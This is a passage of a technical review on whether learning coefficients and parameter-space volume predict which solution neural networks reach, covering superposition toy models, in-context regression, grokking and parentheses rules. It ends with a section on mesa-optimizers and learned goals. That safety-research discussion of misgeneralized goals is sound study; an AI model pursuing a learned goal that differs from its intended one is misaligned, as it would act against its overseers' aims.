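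*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) stud ​ies a problem simple enough for proofs, in which a network must reconstruct a matrix from too few measurements to determine every entry. This is possible only if the matrix has a simple structure, such as rows that are all multiples of one another. The network represents the matrix as a product of weight matrices, with an optional nonlinear function between them. The test score depends only on the parts of the matrix that the measurements leave undetermined.

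They proved that Guess & Check gets worse as width increases if the network is linear or has an antisymmetric activation function such as tanh. In the limit, it does no better than a single random network drawn without looking at the data. In the linear case, this happens because the product of very wide random matrices behaves like a table of independent random numbers, so the measured parts contain no information about the rest. Earlier proofs show that gradient descent generalizes well on this kind of problem, so volume alone can't explain what training finds here.

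Depth has the opposite effect. For linear networks with normalized weights, Alexander and colleagues proved that Guess & Check improves with depth until it generalizes perfectly. A long product of random matrices tends to have one dominant direction, so greater depth gives simple matrices a larger share of the volume. Their experiments agreed with both theorems, and gradient descent generalized well throughout. Peleg and Hein, by contrast, found that depth hurts, though they didn't claim that it always does.

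The theorem about width doesn't apply to ReLU networks, because a ReLU isn't antisymmetric. For those networks, Madhow and Wang (2026) proved a more favorable result in *Deep lifts*. They considered weights drawn uniformly from all settings that fit the data within a set precision, and assumed that a smaller network could also explain the data. If the smaller network has width w and depth d, and the full one has width W and depth D, a network with weights drawn this way has an error rate of at most wdWD/n, up to constants and logarithms.

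The proof adapts the padding argument to real networks. It places a copy of the small network inside the large one and gives the remaining units strongly negative biases. These keep the units switched off, so their outgoing weights have no effect and can take any value. If the small network is stable under small changes, the copied weights can also vary slightly, so the region has positive volume. A network with error rate t fits n random examples with probability of only about e^(−tn). With enough data, the volume around the small network therefore exceeds the total volume of networks with a higher error rate that still fit the examples.

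For example, a network with ten layers of width 1,000 has about 9 million weights. If a network of width 10 explains the data, only about 100,000 of them must stay near particular values. If each of those can vary over a thousandth of its range, the construction fills a fraction of about e^(−690,000) of parameter space. It then outweighs all the networks with an error rate above 10% once n exceeds about 7 million. A guarantee based on all 9 million weights would need far more data, but 7 million examples is still a lot for such a small network.

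The bound also grows with W, so it becomes useless if width increases while the amount of data stays the same. The bound is therefore compatible with Peleg and Hein's results, and random networks may do better than it guarantees.

Madhow and Wang's theorem supports the claim that random networks can generalize, but they deliberately left out the optimizer, so it doesn't establish how often SGD reaches a given solution. It also doesn't establish which of two functions that both explain the data has the larger volume, because the proof gives only a minimum volume for the region around a small network, and the true volume could be much larger.

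Scherlis and Belrose propose testing this more directly by estimating the prior probability of the starting weights that lead to a given behavior after training. This probability, the size of the behavior's catchment, would be almost exactly the probability that SGD finds that behavior. They suggest using the training Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the final weights respond to small changes in the starting weights. Comparing catchments with low-loss volumes would show whether larger solutions are easier to reach, without having to draw random networks until one fits.

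## Do learning coefficients predict which solution a small network moves to?

In a few small systems, researchers can list the competing solutions and work out the loss and learning coefficient, λ, of each. They can then rank the solutions with the free energy formula and compare the ranking with the path training takes. In one of three such systems, the formula correctly predicted where the Bayesian posterior would move. For SGD, learning coefficients help explain the order in which networks pass through solutions, but they are a less reliable guide to where networks stop, and they haven't predicted when networks move.

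### A toy model whose solutions are polygons

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) ran the cleanest of these tests in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*. Superposition means that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. Their network compresses six numbers into two and is trained to reproduce the original six. In each example, one input is between 0 and 1 and the rest are zero.

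The weights give each input an arrow in a plane. When input j has the value x, output i is

ReLU(x · (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) + bᵢ),

where Wᵢ · Wⱼ measures how much arrows i and j overlap and bᵢ is an adjustable number called a bias. Arrows at right angles or wider don't interfere with each other, because their overlap is zero or negative and the ReLU removes it. Four arrows can therefore form a square and reproduce four inputs perfectly, while the other two inputs go unrepresented. In a pentagon, neighboring arrows are only 72 degrees apart, so they overlap, and negative biases have to suppress most of the interference. A hexagon represents all six inputs, with neighbors 60 degrees apart.

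Chen and colleagues proved that these polygons are critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero. They also calculated λ exactly for several polygons by counting free directions. The network has 18 parameters (12 weights and 6 biases). Rotating a hexagon doesn't change the loss, so 17 directions are constrained and λ is half that, 8.5. In a pentagon, the sixth input's two weights and its bias can also vary within limits, which leaves 14 constrained directions and a λ of 7.

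A variant of the pentagon sets the sixth bias to 1/12, so the network always outputs the same small value for the missing input. This lowers the loss slightly but removes the three extra free directions. One of the squares has a fixed bias of the same kind.

| Solution | Loss | λ | Prior cost in nats | Free energy at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square with one fixed bias | 0.10417 | about 5 (estimated) | 2.0 | 140.7 |
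| Pentagon | 0.06874 | 7 | 3.6 | 120.7 |
| Pentagon with fixed bias | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 3.6 | 124.1 |
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 6.4 | 113.3 |

The prior cost is half the sum of the squared weights and biases, which is the penalty a standard normal prior puts on each solution. The last column is the sum of n times the loss, λ log n and the prior cost.

The hexagon's loss is 0.02055 nats per example lower than the pentagon's, but its higher λ adds a penalty of 1.5 log n and its larger weights add 2.75 nats. The total reduction in loss equals these penalties at n = 601, the critical sample size. Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior directly, using ten datasets at each size, and saw the switch from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 examples.

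This is a real prediction, because the losses and λ values came from the model's geometry, not from the samples. It also depended on the constant term, which Chen and colleagues approximated by the prior's contribution alone, so the close agreement may be partly luck. Without that contribution, the formula would have put the switch at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues had trouble sorting the samples into polygons below about 400 examples, and they advise against reading much into the comparison there.

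The SGD experiments used 1,000 training examples. Some runs started near a square, and others started at random draws from the posterior for 100 examples, which made high-loss starting points more likely. In runs that moved between solutions, the loss fell in steps, with plateaus that matched the known polygons, and the estimated λ rose at each step. Only about a quarter of the 30 random seeds that started near a square produced any such move.

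The longest chain of moves SGD made went from a square with a fixed bias to a pentagon and then to the pentagon with a fixed bias. As the number of examples grows, the most probable solution under the posterior also changes from the square to the pentagon, but then it changes to the hexagon. From the table's figures, the hexagon is about 1,700 times as probable as the pentagon at 1,000 examples, yet Chen and colleagues never saw SGD move from the pentagon to the hexagon. SGD did move from the pentagon to the pentagon with a fixed bias, although the latter is about 30 times less probable.

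One likely reason is that turning a pentagon into a hexagon takes more change. All five arrows have to lengthen and move closer together to make room for a sixth, while reaching the fixed-bias version only requires changing the sixth input's weights and bias. Chen and colleagues suggest that distance or a high barrier can keep SGD from making a move that occurs in the posterior, or that the move from pentagon to hexagon may be very unlikely at each step.

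"Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition" proposes a weaker link between SGD training and the Bayesian posterior, called the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis. It says that whenever SGD moves from one solution to another, the posterior's preference also switches from the first to the second at some number of training examples. Since SGD's moves lower the loss, the hypothesis mainly requires the learning coefficient λ to rise with each move. The observed moves fit this, except for two between very degenerate solutions whose weight vectors form a square. For those two, the sample size at which the posterior would switch is too small to tell whether they fit.

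The hypothesis compares only two solutions at a time, so it allows SGD to move to a solution that never has the highest posterior probability. By the same formula, the fixed-bias pentagon becomes more probable than the plain one at about 1,600 examples, when the hexagon is already far more probable than either. The evidence from the squares is also weaker, because Chen and colleagues had to estimate most of the squares' λ values by sampling, and the estimates for the most degenerate squares were negative.

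In this system, λ predicted which solution the posterior would move to and described the general direction of SGD, from high loss and low complexity to low loss and high complexity. It didn't predict where SGD would stop. It also didn't predict when SGD would move, because the network moved while the number of examples stayed at 1,000 during each run. Lakkapragada's second experiment on timing, which was inconclusive, used the same toy model.

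### Transformers that abandon a general method

The polygons differ in how many inputs they represent. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) instead studied two solutions that handle new problems differently. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters to do linear regression from examples in the prompt.

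Each prompt contains 16 pairs of x and y, where x is a list of eight numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The eight weights are the task. They stay the same throughout a prompt, and the transformer has to infer them from the earlier pairs to predict the next y. During training, every task comes from a fixed set of M tasks. Carroll and colleagues varied M from 1 to 32,768 and also trained a transformer on an unlimited supply of tasks.

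There are two good ways to estimate the task t. Ridge regression fits the examples in the prompt while shrinking the weights toward zero:

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY,

where X and Y contain the examples so far, σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix. It works for any task of the same general kind. The specialized method averages the M training tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the prompt:

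t̂ = Σ exp(−Eₘ/2σ²) tₘ / Σ exp(−Eₘ/2σ²),

where Eₘ is the total squared error of task m on the examples so far. This is the best possible method for tasks from the training set, but it can do badly on any others.

As a simple example, suppose x is a single number, the training set contains only the slopes 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.125, its value in the experiment. After one example with x = 1 and y = 0.5, ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.44, while the specialized method estimates 0.999. If the prompt comes from the training set, the true slope is almost certainly 1 and the specialized method is right. If the prompt has a new slope of 0.5, ridge regression is much closer.

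With an intermediate number of tasks M, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then moved away from it toward the specialized method. Their loss on prompts with new tasks fell and then rose. Panwar and colleagues had observed this in 2024. With fewer tasks, the transformers moved more directly toward the specialized method, and with enough tasks they ended near ridge regression.

To compare the transformers' paths, Carroll and colleagues recorded every checkpoint's predictions on the same 512 prompts, which gave 8,192 numbers per checkpoint, and found the directions in which these predictions varied most across all runs. The second direction matched the difference between ridge regression and the specialized method, although neither method was part of the analysis. This is good evidence that the two methods are a natural way to describe what the transformers learned. But the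 first two directions together explained only 27.5% of the variation, so much of the development must involve something else.

Carroll and colleagues use a changing tradeoff between simplicity and accuracy to explain why ridge regression appears during training and later fades, although simplicity alone could explain the first and accuracy alone the second. At first, the specialized method's lower loss doesn't make up for its higher λ, but eventually it does, just as in the free energy formula as n grows.

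The number of tasks, M, affects both sides of this tradeoff. As M grows, the training tasks cover the range of possible tasks more densely, the two methods make more similar predictions, and specializing lowers the loss by less. Specializing probably also raises λ by more, because storing M tasks takes up to 8M numbers. If specializing lowers the loss by 0.01 and raises λ by 100 for some M, the critical sample size is about 117,000. If it lowers the loss by only 0.001 and raises λ by 1,000 for a larger M, the critical sample size is about 16.6 million, which training may never reach.

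At the other extreme, with a single task, the transformer can ignore the examples and always use the same eight weights. This is more accurate than ridge regression and surely simpler too, so there is no tradeoff and no reason for ridge regression to appear first.

Carroll and colleagues estimated the learning coefficients of the competing solutions to check their explanation, and they report that the results support it. But they made these estimates on transformers they had already trained, and they were explaining a pattern that others had found. λ therefore helps to explain the order of the two methods and why it depends on M, but it doesn't predict the training step at which a transformer switches from one to the other. Carroll and colleagues cautiously describe the process as "akin to" Bayesian model selection.

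A difference in learning speed could produce the same order. Carroll and colleagues discuss Nguyen and Reddy's model of a related classification task, in which a network learns to use the examples in its prompt faster than it memorizes answers. If ridge regression is faster to learn, it would appear first even if both solutions had the same λ. Speed alone would not explain why ridge regression later fades, but the other solution's lower loss is an obvious candidate in the regression task.

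The loss difference also limits what this experiment can show about goals. Training favors the specialized method because it is more accurate on the training distribution, whereas the volume argument about goals is about solutions that do equally well in training.

### Delayed generalization in modular addition

Grokking, or delayed generalization, comes closer to that situation. A network fits its training data almost perfectly but does badly on held-out data for a long time, then improves sharply on the held-out data with further training. Since the memorizing and generalizing solutions both have near-zero training loss, a difference in λ could determine which one the network ends up with.

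Cullen and colleagues studied grokking in addition modulo a prime p, where the network adds two numbers and outputs the remainder after division by p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. The network has d = 2p inputs, p for each number, with a 1 in that number's position and zeros elsewhere. K hidden units each take a weighted sum of the inputs and square it. The p outputs, one for each possible answer, are weighted sums of the hidden units.

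For an exact solution that meets certain conditions, they derive

λ = K(d + p − 1)/2.

Each hidden unit has d incoming and p outgoing weights. Because the unit squares its input, doubling its incoming weights and dividing its outgoing weights by four leaves the network's output unchanged. This rescaling gives each unit one free direction, so the other d + p − 1 directions are constrained, and each adds 1/2 to λ.

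With p = 7, d = 14 and K = 10, the formula gives λ = 10 × 20/2 = 100. A regular model with the same number of weights, 210, would have λ = 105, and the ten rescaling directions account for the whole difference. This example only illustrates the count, since Cullen and colleagues estimate that a network needs at least about 13 units to represent addition modulo 7.

The conditions rule out most other kinds of degeneracy. Every unit must be active, meaning that its incoming and outgoing weights aren't all zero, and no unit may duplicate what a combination of others does. Small changes to different units must not cancel out. The number of units is also limited, because 735 numbers determine the function of any quadratic network with 14 inputs and 7 outputs. λ is therefore at most 367.5, so the formula can hold only up to K = 36.

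The formula also assumes that any change in the network's function changes its output on some input in the data, which isn't true of modular addition. Exactly one input is on for each number, so adding a constant to all of a unit's weights for the first number and subtracting it from all its weights for the second changes no output. This gives every unit a second free direction, which lowers λ in the example from 100 to at most 95. Cullen and colleagues use the same fact, that the inputs span only 2p − 1 dimensions, to analyze the memorizing solution.

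The correction is small here, but the formula fails more seriously for a wide network. The main example of grokking has p = 53 and 1,024 hidden units. If all the units are active, the formula gives a λ of about 80,900. But the 53² possible inputs, with 53 outputs each, can impose at most 148,877 constraints, so λ can be at most half that, or about 74,400.

Their measurements do agree with the general form of the formula. The estimated λ of trained networks rose linearly with p and with the number of hidden units. Networks of every width tested learned to generalize, so the wide networks could have used a small solution and left the remaining units idle, but then λ would have stayed about the same as width increased. Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network doesn't simply contain a small network's solution plus unused units. The volume argument about goals assumes that a simpler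 solution leaves more of the network free, but in this case the networks used their spare capacity.

### Which solution has the lower coefficient?

Cullen and colleagues also derived a formula for memorization. Early in training, the incoming weights of the hidden units may barely change while the outgoing weights fit the data. If we treat the incoming weights as fixed, then

λ = ½ · p · min(l, K),

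where l is the number of dimensions that the random hidden units can span. For p = 7, l is at least 13, so with K = 10 the formula gives ½ × 7 × 10 = 35.

The λ values of 35 for memorization and 100 for generalization aren't comparable. The memorizing formula counts only the 70 outgoing weights, while the generalizing formula counts all 210 weights. The memorizing formula also assumes that the network fits every possible sum, but a network that has only memorized its training data doesn't fit the sums held out of training. The lower λ for memorization is therefore not evidence against the explanation of grokking, which requires generalization to be the simpler solution.

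If we let the incoming weights vary too, every exact solution that has ten active units and meets the conditions has a λ of 100. The formula therefore gives structured and unstructured solutions different values only if they use different numbers of units. The claim that memorization has the higher λ is based only on measurements.

Lakkapragada briefly mentions a contrary case from a sine-wave regression task, where a wide ReLU network that memorized the data had a lower estimated λ than a compact model that generalized. The two models have different parameter spaces, so a single training run can't move between them, but the comparison shows that a low λ doesn't by itself indicate generalization.

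To measure λ during grokking, Cullen and colleagues trained networks for up to 100,000 passes on 40% of the 2,809 possible sums modulo 53. Their estimate of λ rose to a peak and then fell as performance on the held-out sums improved. It closely followed the validation loss, even though they calculated it from the training data alone. The pattern was similar for other primes, widths, learning rates and strengths of weight decay.

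They also measured how severe grokking was by averaging the gap between training and validation accuracy over each run that eventually generalized. A network with perfect training accuracy throughout, whose validation accuracy jumped from zero to perfect halfway through the run, would score 0.5. Higher learning rates led to lower scores and lower peaks in λ. Cullen and colleagues suggest that larger steps steer training away from less degenerate solutions, but they call this an interpretation and don't claim to derive it from the theory.

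In a 2023 hackathon project, *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob also found that the estimated λ followed the validation loss, as Cullen and colleagues note. Lakkapragada reports that Panickssery and Vaintrob also found that λ grew linearly with p in networks that had generalized. Both formulas above are linear in p when the number of units is fixed and small enough, so linear growth doesn't distinguish generalization from memorization. The repeated finding that λ falls during generalization is more relevant.

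Even that finding warrants caution, because changing only the sampler's step size and the strength of its pull toward the trained weights changed Cullen and colleagues' estimate for the same network by orders of magnitude. They therefore kept the settings fixed and compared only relative values.

Fixed settings don't remove the problem if the weights shrink during training. Smaller weights can reduce the curvature of the loss, which can lower the estimate without any change in the true λ. Cullen and colleagues trained with weight decay, so shrinking weights could explain part of the measured fall. Weight decay may also help cause grokking directly. Cullen and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2023), who suppressed or induced grokking by constraining the size of the weights.

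If memorization does have a higher λ, the free energy formula correctly favors the solution that these networks end up with. But Cullen and colleagues measured λ during training, so they learned that the generalizing solution had the lower value only after a network had reached it. To predict which solution a network would reach, they would have needed reliable λ values for both solutions beforehand, and their formulas don't provide those.

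The formula can't explain the delay either. The dataset stays the same size throughout the run, so a network that followed the posterior closely would not be expected to spend thousands of passes at the memorizing solution first. Cullen and colleagues leave the delay to be explained by the dynamics of optimization, which fits the weak link between free energy and timing in Lakkapragada's grokking runs.

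## Can learning coefficients predict which of two rules wins when both fit the data perfectly?

Ordinary held-out data can separate memorizing from generalizing in modular addition, but not goals like those in CoinRun, which lead to the same behavior everywhere in distribution. Wang and Murfet studied two such rules for judging strings of parentheses. They measured how individual training strings affect each rule's learning coefficient, λ, and used the results to design two new training datasets. Both datasets shifted transformers toward the intended rule. But Wang and Murfet didn't test whether λ predicts the size of the shift, and the new strings may have worked simply by making one rule easier to learn.

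### Two rules for parentheses

The task comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, where Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to label strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. Under the Equal-Count rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. The Nested rule also requires that, reading from left to right, closing parentheses never outnumber opening ones. The string `(()())` is valid under both rules, `))` is invalid under both, and `))((` is valid only under Equal-Count.

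The training data had 200,000 distinct strings of up to 40 parentheses, half valid under both rules and half invalid under both. Li and colleagues left out strings on which the rules disagree, such as ))((, and used 1,000 of them as an out-of-distribution test. They scored the answers by the Nested rule, so a network that follows Nested scores 1 on this test and one that follows Equal-Count scores 0.

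They trained 270 transformers, and all reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from the training distribution. On the revealing strings, 66 scored exactly 0 and 28 scored at least 0.9, but only three followed Nested without error. Another 18 classified each revealing string by its first parenthesis alone, which gives a score of about 0.55. That rule would misclassify half of the invalid training strings, so these networks must have handled ordinary strings differently.

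Depth had the largest effect on which rule a network learned. Of the 66 networks that scored 0, 61 had one layer, and no one-layer network learned Nested. Two-layer networks tended toward Nested, and only about 2% of them scored below 0.2. Three-layer networks varied most, with 20 of the 90 scoring below 0.1 and 13 scoring at least 0.9. Weight decay moved one-layer and three-layer networks toward Equal-Count but two-layer networks toward Nested. The number of attention heads made no significant difference. LSTMs, recurrent networks that read a string one symbol at a time, all scored above 0.6.

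Chance also played a large part. Changing only the starting weights or the order of the data could change a network's score by more than 0.9.

Two-layer transformers rarely learned Equal-Count, although it seems the simpler rule, since Nested includes it and adds a check at every position. If simple rules fill more of parameter space, Equal-Count should have won. Li and colleagues conclude that which rule is simplest depends on the architecture and training settings. The learning coefficient λ could in principle reflect this dependence.

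### Finding strings that separate the rules

If two solutions fit equally well, the posterior favors the one with the lower λ. Wang and Murfet therefore tried to raise λ for one rule relative to the other by changing the training data. Their method, which they call patterning, starts from a desired form of generalization and works back to the data that should produce it.

The method relies on a quantity called susceptibility. For a string x, let ℓₓ(w) be the loss of network w on x, and let L(w) be its average loss over the training distribution. Around a trained network w*, the susceptibility to x is

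χₓ = −Cov[L(w) − L(w*), ℓₓ(w) − L(w)],

where Cov is the covariance over nearby networks, drawn with the same noisy sampler that estimates λ. The susceptibility is positive if the loss on x tends to rise less than the average loss when noise makes the network worse. Giving such a string more weight makes the loss less steep around w*, so the same noise carries the weights farther and the original loss rises more.

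1. Wang and Murfet took 30 of the 270 transformers, all with two or three layers, four attention heads per layer and a weight decay of 0.001. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization*, had already released the weights of 270 transformers trained on this kind of task.
2. They measured the susceptibility of each network to 1,024 random training strings.
3. They averaged the results over the three networks that scored highest on the revealing strings, to represent Nested, and over the three that scored lowest, to represent Equal-Count.
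4. They subtracted one average from the other for each string and looked at the strings with the largest differences.
5. They generated many more strings of the same kinds and swapped them for random invalid strings in the training data.
6. They trained 100 new transformers on each dataset, using ten sets of starting weights and ten data orders.

Step 4 comes from finding the smallest change in the strings' weights that lowers λ for Nested and raises it by the same amount for Equal-Count. If the two rules' susceptibilities have equal sums of squares across the strings, the change in each string's weight is proportional to its susceptibility for Equal-Count minus its susceptibility for Nested. Reversing the sign of every change favors Equal-Count instead.

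The strings with the highest susceptibility for Nested relative to Equal-Count were mostly "almost nested", meaning they would be valid without the last two closing parentheses, as in (()))). The strings at the other extreme were "almost equal", meaning their numbers of opening and closing parentheses differed by two, and they had more closing than opening parentheses for much of their length. Some valid strings were slightly more extreme, but Wang and Murfet couldn't see what they had in common and used the invalid ones instead.

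The reference networks weren't perfect examples of the rules. Those for Nested scored between 0.911 and 0.915, so they misjudged about 9% of the revealing strings. One of them had two layers, while the others had three. The Equal-Count networks scored 0, 0.001 and 0.111.

### What the new data did

Wang and Murfet measured λ on all three datasets for 15 of the original three-layer networks, which lets us check whether the new data changed λ as intended.

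| Training data | λ of Equal-Count networks | λ of Nested networks | Mean score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | baseline | baseline | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | nearly unchanged | much higher | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | lower | much lower | 0.497 |

As planned, the "almost nested" strings raised λ for Nested and barely changed it for Equal-Count, and all 100 retrained networks learned Equal-Count. The λ measurements came from networks trained on the original data, so they didn't depend on how retraining turned out.

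Wang and Murfet designed the "almost equal" strings to raise λ for Equal-Count, but λ fell for both rules. It fell much further for Nested, so the difference still moved in Nested's favor, and more of the retrained networks learned Nested. They suggest that the theory may have failed here because it assumes tiny changes to the data, and their changes were large. They report removing 67,100 invalid strings and adding four copies of each of 19,000 new ones, which means that copies of the new strings made up about 70% of the roughly 109,000 invalid strings that resulted.

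The selection method is another possible explanation. A large difference between two susceptibilities can mean that one is high or that the other is low, so choosing strings by the difference didn't guarantee that λ would rise for Equal-Count.

Susceptibility and λ can also move in opposite directions, because the susceptibility formula tracks the original loss while λ on new data depends on the new loss. For example, a single weight with a curvature of 5, sampled at this task's settings (nβ = 100 and γ = 500), has an average excess loss of 0.0025 and an estimated λ of 0.25. If extra strings halve the curvature, the weight spreads out and the average excess in the original loss rises by a third, to 0.0033, but the estimate of λ on the new data falls by a third, to 0.17. The direct measurements of λ are therefore better evidence than the susceptibilities.

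The mean score of 0.497 is also hard to interpret. To generate "almost equal" strings, Wang and Murfet required the running count of opening minus closing parentheses to be below zero for at least as many steps as it is above zero. Their procedure applies this condition at every step, so every added string would have to start with a closing parenthesis. Only about 3.7% of random strings met their conditions, which fits this strict reading. If the condition applied only to the whole string, at least 12% would qualify at any length up to 40.

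A network could reject every such string from its first symbol alone. This shortcut would score about 0.55 on the revealing strings, so a mean near 0.5 doesn't prove that half of the networks learned Nested. Li and colleagues found that no network with two or three layers ended up using the shortcut on the original data, but the new data made it much more useful.

### Direction and odds

The free energy formula predicts which rule is favored and by what odds. At equal loss, and leaving out the constant term, a rule whose λ is lower by Δλ is favored by odds of n^Δλ to 1, where n is the number of examples. With 200,000 examples, a Δλ of 1 gives odds of 200,000 to 1. If each network follows one rule exactly, a mean score of 0.310 corresponds to odds of roughly 2.2 to 1 for Equal-Count, which requires a Δλ of only 0.07.

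The shift to a mean of 0.497 would likewise require Δλ to change by about 0.07. A change in Δλ that was noticeable across 15 networks was probably much larger. If so, the formula predicts a far more lopsided result than retraining produced. The formula fits the "almost nested" result more easily, because it predicts that fewer than one network in 100 would learn Nested for any Δλ above about 0.4. Wang and Murfet didn't calculate these odds. They attribute the weaker effect of the "almost equal" strings to how common such strings already were in the original data.

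Equal-Count was the more common rule on the original data, so the formula implies that it had the lower λ there, unless the constant term favored it enough to outweigh a higher λ. Checking this would have been the most direct test of whether λ predicts the winner, but in their discussion Wang and Murfet compare each network's λ across datasets and don't use the original values to predict the majority.

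The assumption of equal loss is also hard to satisfy, because networks with perfect accuracy can still differ in confidence and therefore in loss. A difference of 0.0001 nats per string amounts to 20 nats over 200,000 strings, more than a Δλ of 1 contributes. The roughly 37,000 new strings in the "almost nested" dataset could have created such a difference. If the best Nested network in a region has a loss 0.001 nats higher on these strings than its Equal-Count counterpart, and the two have equal loss elsewhere, the posterior odds shift toward Equal-Count by 37 nats without any change in λ.

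If both rules do fit with exactly zero loss, the new data can't have changed the true λ of either one. The added strings could already occur under the original distribution, so the new datasets mainly change how often each kind appears. If no string becomes more than k times as common or as rare, the average loss of every nearby network changes by a factor between 1/k and k. This affects the volume law in the same way as changing the tolerance by at most that factor, which alters the constant c but not the exponent λ.

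This argument and the equal-loss formula both assume zero loss, although real networks have a small positive loss. The argument suggests that the estimates changed because the loss became steeper or shallower at the scale the sampler explores. That could still change how much parameter space each rule fills at a given loss tolerance, but the resulting advantage wouldn't grow with log n.

Li and colleagues offer a useful standard for predicting the rule from in-distribution data alone. They looked for attention heads that track where a string has had more closing than opening parentheses, which suggest that a network follows Nested. They scored this predictor by how often it ranks a random Nested network above a random one of another kind, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.85 on held-out networks. A predictor using depth, number of heads and weight decay scored 0.95, but only 0.54 on combinations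 of depth and weight decay that were missing from the data used to fit it. The attention heads still scored 0.73 on those combinations. One could score λ in the same way, but this would test whether λ identifies the rule a trained network follows, not whether it predicts the rule before training.

### An explanation without volume

The added strings may have changed the outcome through the ordinary training signal. A network can reject an invalid string by detecting that its counts differ, or by detecting a point where closing parentheses outnumber opening ones. An "almost nested" string has no such point until its last two symbols, so counting accurately helps the network reject it, but looking for such a point early in the string doesn't. After the swap, about 37% of the invalid strings were almost nested, which should push networks toward Equal-Count.

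A rough count is of little use on an "almost equal" string, because its counts differ by only two, the smallest nonzero difference possible in a string of even length. But closing parentheses outnumber opening ones for much of the string, and a network that detects this can reject it easily. Training on such strings should therefore push networks toward Nested instead. This account correctly predicts both results without using λ or volume.

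The paper's other main experiment can be explained in a similar way. Wang and Murfet trained a language model with 3 million parameters and changed how much each token counted toward its loss. They targeted the induction circuit, a group of attention heads that continue a repeated sequence by copying what followed it earlier. Setting the weight of the most relevant tokens to zero almost entirely prevented the circuit from forming, while quadrupling it made the circuit form earlier and more strongly. Susceptibilities identified the right tokens, which is a practical success, although measuring them took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. But removing those tokens from the loss removes much of the gradient that trains the model to copy, so we'd expect the circuit to fail to form whether or not training follows the posterior.

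Li and colleagues found that networks that learned Nested often settled on it long after they had fit the training data, which suggests that early gradients don't fully explain which rule wins. If the rule can change while accuracy stays near perfect, something must favor one low-loss region over another. That could be larger volume, but it could also be weight decay or the small gradients that remain while the loss is above zero.

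A better control would separate the two explanations by changing the order of the training data. The posterior depends on which examples a network was trained on but not on their order. One group of networks could train on the "almost nested" strings at the start and another group at the end, with the same total number of copies of every string. If training sampled from the posterior, both groups would split between the rules in the same proportions. If the strings act mainly through early gradients, the first group should contain more Equal-Count networks. A difference between the groups would be evidence that training doesn't sample from the posterior, though volume could still have some smaller influence.

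Another control would match the training signal while varying λ. It would use invalid strings that are as close to valid as the "almost nested" ones and also stay above zero until near the end, but leave the difference in λ between the rules unchanged. If these strings also eliminated Nested, the original result could be explained without the change in λ.

The most demanding test would vary the number of added strings, using 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000, for example. For each number, researchers would estimate the loss, λ and constant term of both rules and publish the predicted odds before retraining. If the gradient explanation is right, adding more strings should also have a larger effect, but there is no reason to expect the log odds to follow the difference in free energy.

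## Does degeneracy favor general-purpose search or a collection of heuristics?

A network can follow either rule for parentheses without having a goal, but the volume argument about goals assumes that an agent's weights represent one. An agent can instead succeed in training by storing many separate rules for particular situations. A simple count of constrained parameters favors searching for ways to reach a goal over stored rules once training includes enough common situations. Stored rules have other advantages, though, and the game-playing networks that researchers have examined closely seem to combine search with stored rules.

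### Two kinds of solution

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A trained network that does this is called a mesa-optimizer. Whether a network qualifies depends on its internal workings, not its behavior. A bottle cap, for example, is not an optimizer, because it keeps water in a bottle without running any search.

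A heuristic, in contrast, maps a type of situation directly to an action, such as "jump when an enemy is one step ahead". With enough heuristics, a network could behave in every training level as if it had a goal. The CoinRun agent might have moved right because it searched for a path to the end of the level, or because moving right was one of its heuristics. Blocking the usual route would reveal the difference, since a search could find a detour that no heuristic covers.

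### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues expect training to favor less complex networks, and they regard search as a compressed form of the behavior it produces. In their example, a network must find its way through one long, complicated maze. A general procedure for finding a path through any maze has a shorter description than a list of every turn in this one, so a strong enough preference for short descriptions could produce a network that solves all mazes, even if it trained on only one.

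The saving from using search instead of a collection of heuristics depends on the task. Search has no advantage in tic-tac-toe, where simple rules are enough for perfect play, or on random labels, which have no common structure to compress. Chess and Go have vast numbers of positions, but one strategy, a tree search guided by heuristics, works well in all of them.

Hubinger and colleagues also give a toy model based on training effort. Suppose training can supply P bits of selection, where each bit halves the set of policies under consideration, and the environment contains N situations that each need completely different behavior. Building a network that supplies x bits of its own selection whenever it acts uses up f(x) of training's bits. Training has to spread the rest over all N situations, so each situation receives a total of

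(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

Another bit of search is worth adding if building it takes fewer than N bits of training. With P = 10,000 and, for illustration, f(x) = x², the best network for N = 10 situations gets 5 bits from search and 997.5 from direct tuning. For 100 situations, it gets 50 bits from search and 75 from direct tuning, and for 200 it relies on search alone.

This model describes how effort is distributed during training, so it doesn't imply anything about volume. The compression argument, however, can be restated in terms of volume. If each heuristic constrains its own parameters, a heuristic network's learning coefficient, λ, grows with the number of situations, while a search network's stays about the same. Like the padding argument, this version may not hold for every architecture.

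The closest experimental parallel is Carroll and colleagues' work on linear regression, where task variety favored a general method, ridge regression, over stored answers. However, ridge regression isn't a search for actions that reach a goal.

### An illustrative count

As an invented example, suppose a search procedure constrains 10,000 parameters, a pointer to its goal constrains another 100, and each heuristic constrains 50 and handles one situation. Search then constrains 10,100 parameters, as many as 202 heuristics do. The search network is therefore more degenerate than the heuristic network only if there are more than 202 situations to handle.

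The goal pointer accounts for only two of those 202 situations, so doubling the number of parameters needed to specify the goal would barely change whether search is favored.

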